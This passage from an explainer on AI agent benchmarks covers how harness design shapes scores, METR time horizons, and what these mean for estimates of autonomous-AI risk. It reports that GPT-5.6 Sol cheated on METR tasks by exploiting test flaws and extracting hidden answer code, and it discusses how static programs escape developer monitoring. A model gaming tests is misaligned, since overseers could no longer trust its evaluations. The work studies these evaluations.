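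Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the plans for ALFWorld. The ratings barely correlated with the agent's success (at most 0.18). Running an agent's plans is therefore a better test of how well it plans than judging how the plans read.

Another experiment used software to control how the agent carried out its plan. One version held the agent to its original plan, and another let it revise the remaining steps after each step. Revising did better in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the fixed plan did better in the other five. Revising did better with all three models on ALFWorld, where an agent often has to search for an object before it knows where to go next.

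In some cases, the software made a bigger difference than revising did. Gemma-4-26B completed 11% of the ALFWorld tasks in an ordinary loop, 52% when held to a fixed plan, and 60% when the software divided the task into sub-goals and gave them to the model one at a time. The model was the same each time, so it can't account for all of the improvement.

### Credit for the model and credit for the harness

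When a harness fixes the order of steps, detects that an agent is repeating itself or makes it check its work, the harness's developers have made some of the decisions. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that agent scores need a description of the harness, measured how much this can matter by running three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one managed the model's context better and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

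| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The checks and recovery rules in the full harness added 1.5 to 9 points. At least 14% of GLM-5.1's successes were ones it didn't achieve without those rules, though with two runs per combination, some of that could be chance. Someone who saw only its final score might attribute its recoveries from mistakes to the model's own judgment.

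Whether the model or the harness matters more depends on which models and harnesses a study includes. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores, so the model was bound to seem unimportant. Shi and colleagues got the opposite result by running eight models of very different strength on 54 benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between harnesses. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three existing harnesses on their corrected coding benchmark. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in results, while the model explained 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

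Scores may still depend on the harness as models improve. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses and found that stronger models' average scores varied less between harnesses, but the share of tasks they got completely right varied no less. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider's harness but at most 62.7% with the standard one.

However, some help from a harness takes no credit away from the model. Astra's provider harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long histories, but it contains no strategy for the games, so Astra still makes the decisions. A model deserves less credit when the harness has strategies built in. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one ARC-AGI-3 game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed for such games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness apparently supplied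 an approach that suited the first game, and Opus couldn't come up with one for the second.

François Chollet of ARC Prize takes a similar position. The Decoder reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer, provided they weren't developed for the benchmark and developers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both its standard harness and the providers' own harnesses.

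### What developers should disclose

Papers don't always give this information. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) calls it "harness drift" when papers report scores on the same benchmark from different harnesses without specifying which ones. Differences between harnesses can change scores a lot. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 τ-bench retail tasks fell from 67% to 40% when only the harness's agent strategy changed, although that is a difference of just four tasks.

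Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" to accompany every score. It would describe where the agent runs and its limits, its tools, what goes into its context, how the loop decides to retry or stop, what it records, how it checks results, and which actions need permission. For claims about runtime judgment, the rules for retrying, stopping and checking matter most, because code can make these decisions, which readers would otherwise attribute to the model.

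Zhang and colleagues accept that separating the model from its harness is artificial for customers choosing a product, since they buy the two together, but point out that leaderboards usually rank models. Requiring the same harness for everyone makes comparisons simpler, but a standard harness can hide what a model is able to do, as GPT-5.6 Sol's missing memory showed.

Disclosure alone also can't show how many successes depended on the harness. A card might state that the harness stops an agent from repeating an action, but evaluators would have to run the same tasks without that rule to find out how often it prevented a failure.

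## What does it change in estimates of risk from autonomous AI?

Risk analysts use agents' scores to judge whether an AI system could do something dangerous with little human help, such as break into a company's network or speed up AI research. They usually have to extrapolate from short, tidy tasks to longer and less predictable ones. This extrapolation is less reliable if a script could have achieved most of the score.

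### How scores become a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure for such extrapolations. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an agent six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results:

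$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon (the value of $t$ at which this chance is 50%), and $\beta$ sets how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

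The trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. METR's January 2026 version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling uncertain human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

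The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

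A one-hour task counts the same toward the time horizon whether it requires one decision or twenty. Nobody seems to have measured what share of METR's tasks could be scripted. METR excludes plain repetition, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems, which would be hard to script. But METR also says that agents finish faster than people partly because they can often write the code in one go, which suggests that some tasks need few observations.

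### Messier tasks and stricter reviewers

METR has studied a related problem it calls "messiness". In the original time-horizon paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) scored tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, irreversible mistakes, and information the agent has to find for itself. They compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each additional feature lowered success by about eight percentage points.

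None of their tasks had more than eight of the 16 features, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would have at least nine. Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier ones.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) also compared automatic grading with "holistic" grading, in which a person reviews the whole result. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but reviewers found that none of its solutions was ready to use without changes. The code often worked but had too few tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. Newer agents have a similar problem. Human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study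 Shows* (2026).

These gaps have several causes, not only missing judgment. A project's formatting rules exist before the agent starts, so a script could apply them. Of the 16 messiness features, some require an agent to react to what it finds, while others only make its mistakes more serious or its work harder to grade.

The same caution applies to tests on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with those extrapolated from METR's data. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, and part from missing context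 or stricter grading.

### Fifty steps with one decision or ten

A simple calculation shows how much the number of decisions could matter. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, $k$ of which need judgment. The agent gets each routine step right with probability $r$ and each judgment right with probability $j$. If the steps are independent and the agent can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing is

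$$r^{\,n-k} \, j^{\,k}$$

If an agent gets each routine step right with probability $r = 0.99$ and each judgment right with probability $j = 0.8$, it completes a 50-step task with one judgment $0.99^{49} \times 0.8 \approx 49\%$ of the time. If ten of the 50 steps are judgments, it completes the task $0.99^{40} \times 0.8^{10} \approx 7\%$ of the time.

The same agent's horizon, the task length at which its success falls to half, would therefore be about 48 steps if one step in 50 needs judgment and about 13 if one step in five does. An analyst who measured the agent on the first kind of task and applied the result to the second would overestimate its horizon almost fourfold.

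The difference narrows if the agent notices some of its wrong judgments and gets one more try at each, again with an 80% chance of success.

| Wrong judgments the agent notices | One judgment in 50 steps | Ten judgments in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Half | 54% | 19% |
| All | 59% | 44% |

Recovery is impossible when a mistake can't be undone, which is one reason to record irreversible steps separately.

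The assumption that an agent's judgments are independent is also doubtful. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent is better suited to some tasks than others, so its judgments within a task probably succeed or fail together to some extent. In the extreme case, the agent would get all ten judgments right on 80% of tasks and none right on the others. It would still get 80% of judgments right overall, but it would finish 54% of the ten-judgment tasks instead of 7%.

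Risk also depends on how many attempts someone can make. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Such an agent is little use to a company that needs reliable work, but it may be enough for an attacker if failed attempts take few resources and nobody notices them.

The 99% and 80% figures are invented. To replace them with real values, researchers would have to identify which of an agent's steps needed judgment, and they can't do that from the agent's records alone.

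### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what they will do when a model reaches one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises a threshold in Anthropic's policy of July 2026. Anthropic meets it when capabilities progress, or it expects them to progress, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's research work is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

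Cotra's view rests partly on an outside investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from routine work.

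Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold doesn't depend on that answer, because the threshold concerns the speed of progress and not how AI produced it. But the answer matters for what happens next. If AI completes a fraction $f$ of research work instantly and doesn't speed up the rest, research goes

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. AI that did only the routine half would double the speed of research, enough to meet the threshold. Progress would then stay at that speed until AI also sped up the half that needs judgment. METR apparently saw no such limit approaching. According to Mowshowitz, it observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, which is some evidence that AI is helping with more than routine work or that the remaining part is small.

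Thresholds for what a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack by itself, depend more on how evaluators interpret test results. If most of the test tasks could be scripted, a high score may overstate how well the model would handle an unfamiliar target.

### Harm that needs no judgment during the task

Fixed programs can cause serious harm, so the fact that scripts can complete much of a benchmark doesn't justify lowering every estimate of risk. In May 2017, a self-spreading program called WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. A month later, another program, NotPetya, caused damage that the US government estimated at more than $10 billion. Both were fixed programs whose developers made the important decisions before releasing them, and no model or person had to choose the next step on each infected machine.

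A model that can write harmful static programs on request makes them easier to produce, even if it would do badly as an agent. The deflationary argument, that success on scriptable tasks shows little about runtime judgment, doesn't reduce this risk, because the harm doesn't depend on runtime judgment. A finished program may also be harder for a developer to control than an agent. An agent calls its model at every step, so the company running the model can monitor it and cut it off. A static program makes no such calls, so the company can intervene only by refusing to write the code when somebody asks for it.

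A low scriptable share isn't reassuring either, since an agent that solves tasks no script can solve may be harder to stop. A fixed program stops spreading once defenders close the route it uses, unless its author prepared another. An agent that replans could look for a new route.

Which evidence matters most depends on the scenario.

| Scenario | What the AI has to do | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
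| Someone releases a harmful program that a model wrote | Write the program once | Whether the model's programs work |
| An agent breaks into a network that nobody is watching | Find a route by itself | Tests with no planned route |
| An agent operates while defenders respond | Keep changing its plan | Tests with active defenders |
| AI speeds up AI research | Do routine work and choose what to try next | Coding tests, and tests of research decisions |

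### Choosing the next experiment

Most AI research benchmarks test coding and research decisions together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them. On each of eight research tasks, the model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model under test then chooses the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or 120 hours have passed.

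The main score is a "compute multiplier". If the expert baseline needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain result and the model needs 10, its multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task with the same coding agent, and used the best attempt as the baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, have doubled about every 14.6 months.

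The records give some idea of how the models used what they observed. Older models often settled on their first workable solution and only adjusted its settings, which a script could also do. Newer models kept improving their solutions for longer. After 30 hours of computing, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still produced a better solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to find out how much of a gain was luck. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

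The multiplier doesn't isolate runtime judgment completely, because a model that knows the field well might have been able to write most of its list of experiments before it saw any results. To test this, researchers could have the same model commit to a full list at the start, then compare its score with the one it gets when it chooses experiments as it goes. The ratio of the two scores would be the research version of the adaptivity gap.

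Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks also give quick and reliable feedback, which real research often lacks. They rate the tasks at an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original tasks. They made messier versions of four tasks by hiding how the grader calculated the score and withholding the data the model would normally use to check its progress. On these versions, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

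Models seem weaker at deciding what is worth studying. In a test from METR's November update, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The gap may be closing, since METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This kind of judgment is also hard to grade. For TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, Anthropic estimates that human researchers pick the preferred proposal only 77% of the time.

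Neither of these tests requires an agent to react to an environment. Judgment about research directions and judgment during a task are different skills, and a forecast of automated research needs evidence about both.

### A network with no planned way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI agents on simulated company networks. The designers of its earlier networks included a weak route for agents to find. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), AISI announced results on a harder network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

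| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, so its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", a cyber capability threshold in OpenAI's framework.

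The models' success on AISI's hardened cyber range is strong evidence of judgment during the task. They received only a goal, and the designers had planned no route that someone could have copied into a script. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

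The test conditions limit how far the result applies. Zorz lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion.
- One of the operating system's security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
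- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The models had one narrow goal.

The lack of a response from defenders matters most because the models had to discover how an unfamiliar system worked and find a plan, but didn't have to change that plan as the system adapted to them. Defenders who investigated and closed routes during the attack would perturb the task, and a plan that had worked a minute earlier could fail. Repeating the test with active defenders would show how well the models replan.

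Other conditions may have made the result too low. AISI points out that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could have helped the models. It also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### What evaluators should report

An average score isn't enough for a risk estimate that depends on judgment. An evaluator could make the estimate much better by publishing:

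- separate success rates, and separate time horizons where there are enough tasks, for tasks that a script completes and tasks that no script has completed
- the result of every run on every task, so that analysts can see whether failures are independent
- how often the agent noticed and corrected its own mistakes, and which mistakes it couldn't undo
- how many attempts the agent had, and what each one cost
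- whether anyone or anything in the environment responded to the agent, and whether safeguards were on
- how well the model's own programs work when they run without it, since misuse may require nothing more

The first item would have the largest effect on extrapolation. In the 50-step example, an analyst would learn far more from separate horizons of 48 steps on mostly routine tasks and 13 steps on tasks full of decisions than from an average of the two. Evaluators can publish these results for sensitive tests without releasing the tasks or the programs.

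They should also report how they count cheating. When METR (2026) started to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test or used forbidden strategies. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

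When a model completes a task by breaking the rules, the run is weak evidence of the skill the task was meant to test, so it should count as a failure when the time horizon is calculated. But a risk analyst should still see the run, because the model found a route that the test's designers hadn't planned and took it despite the rules. Both facts are relevant to what it might do outside a test.
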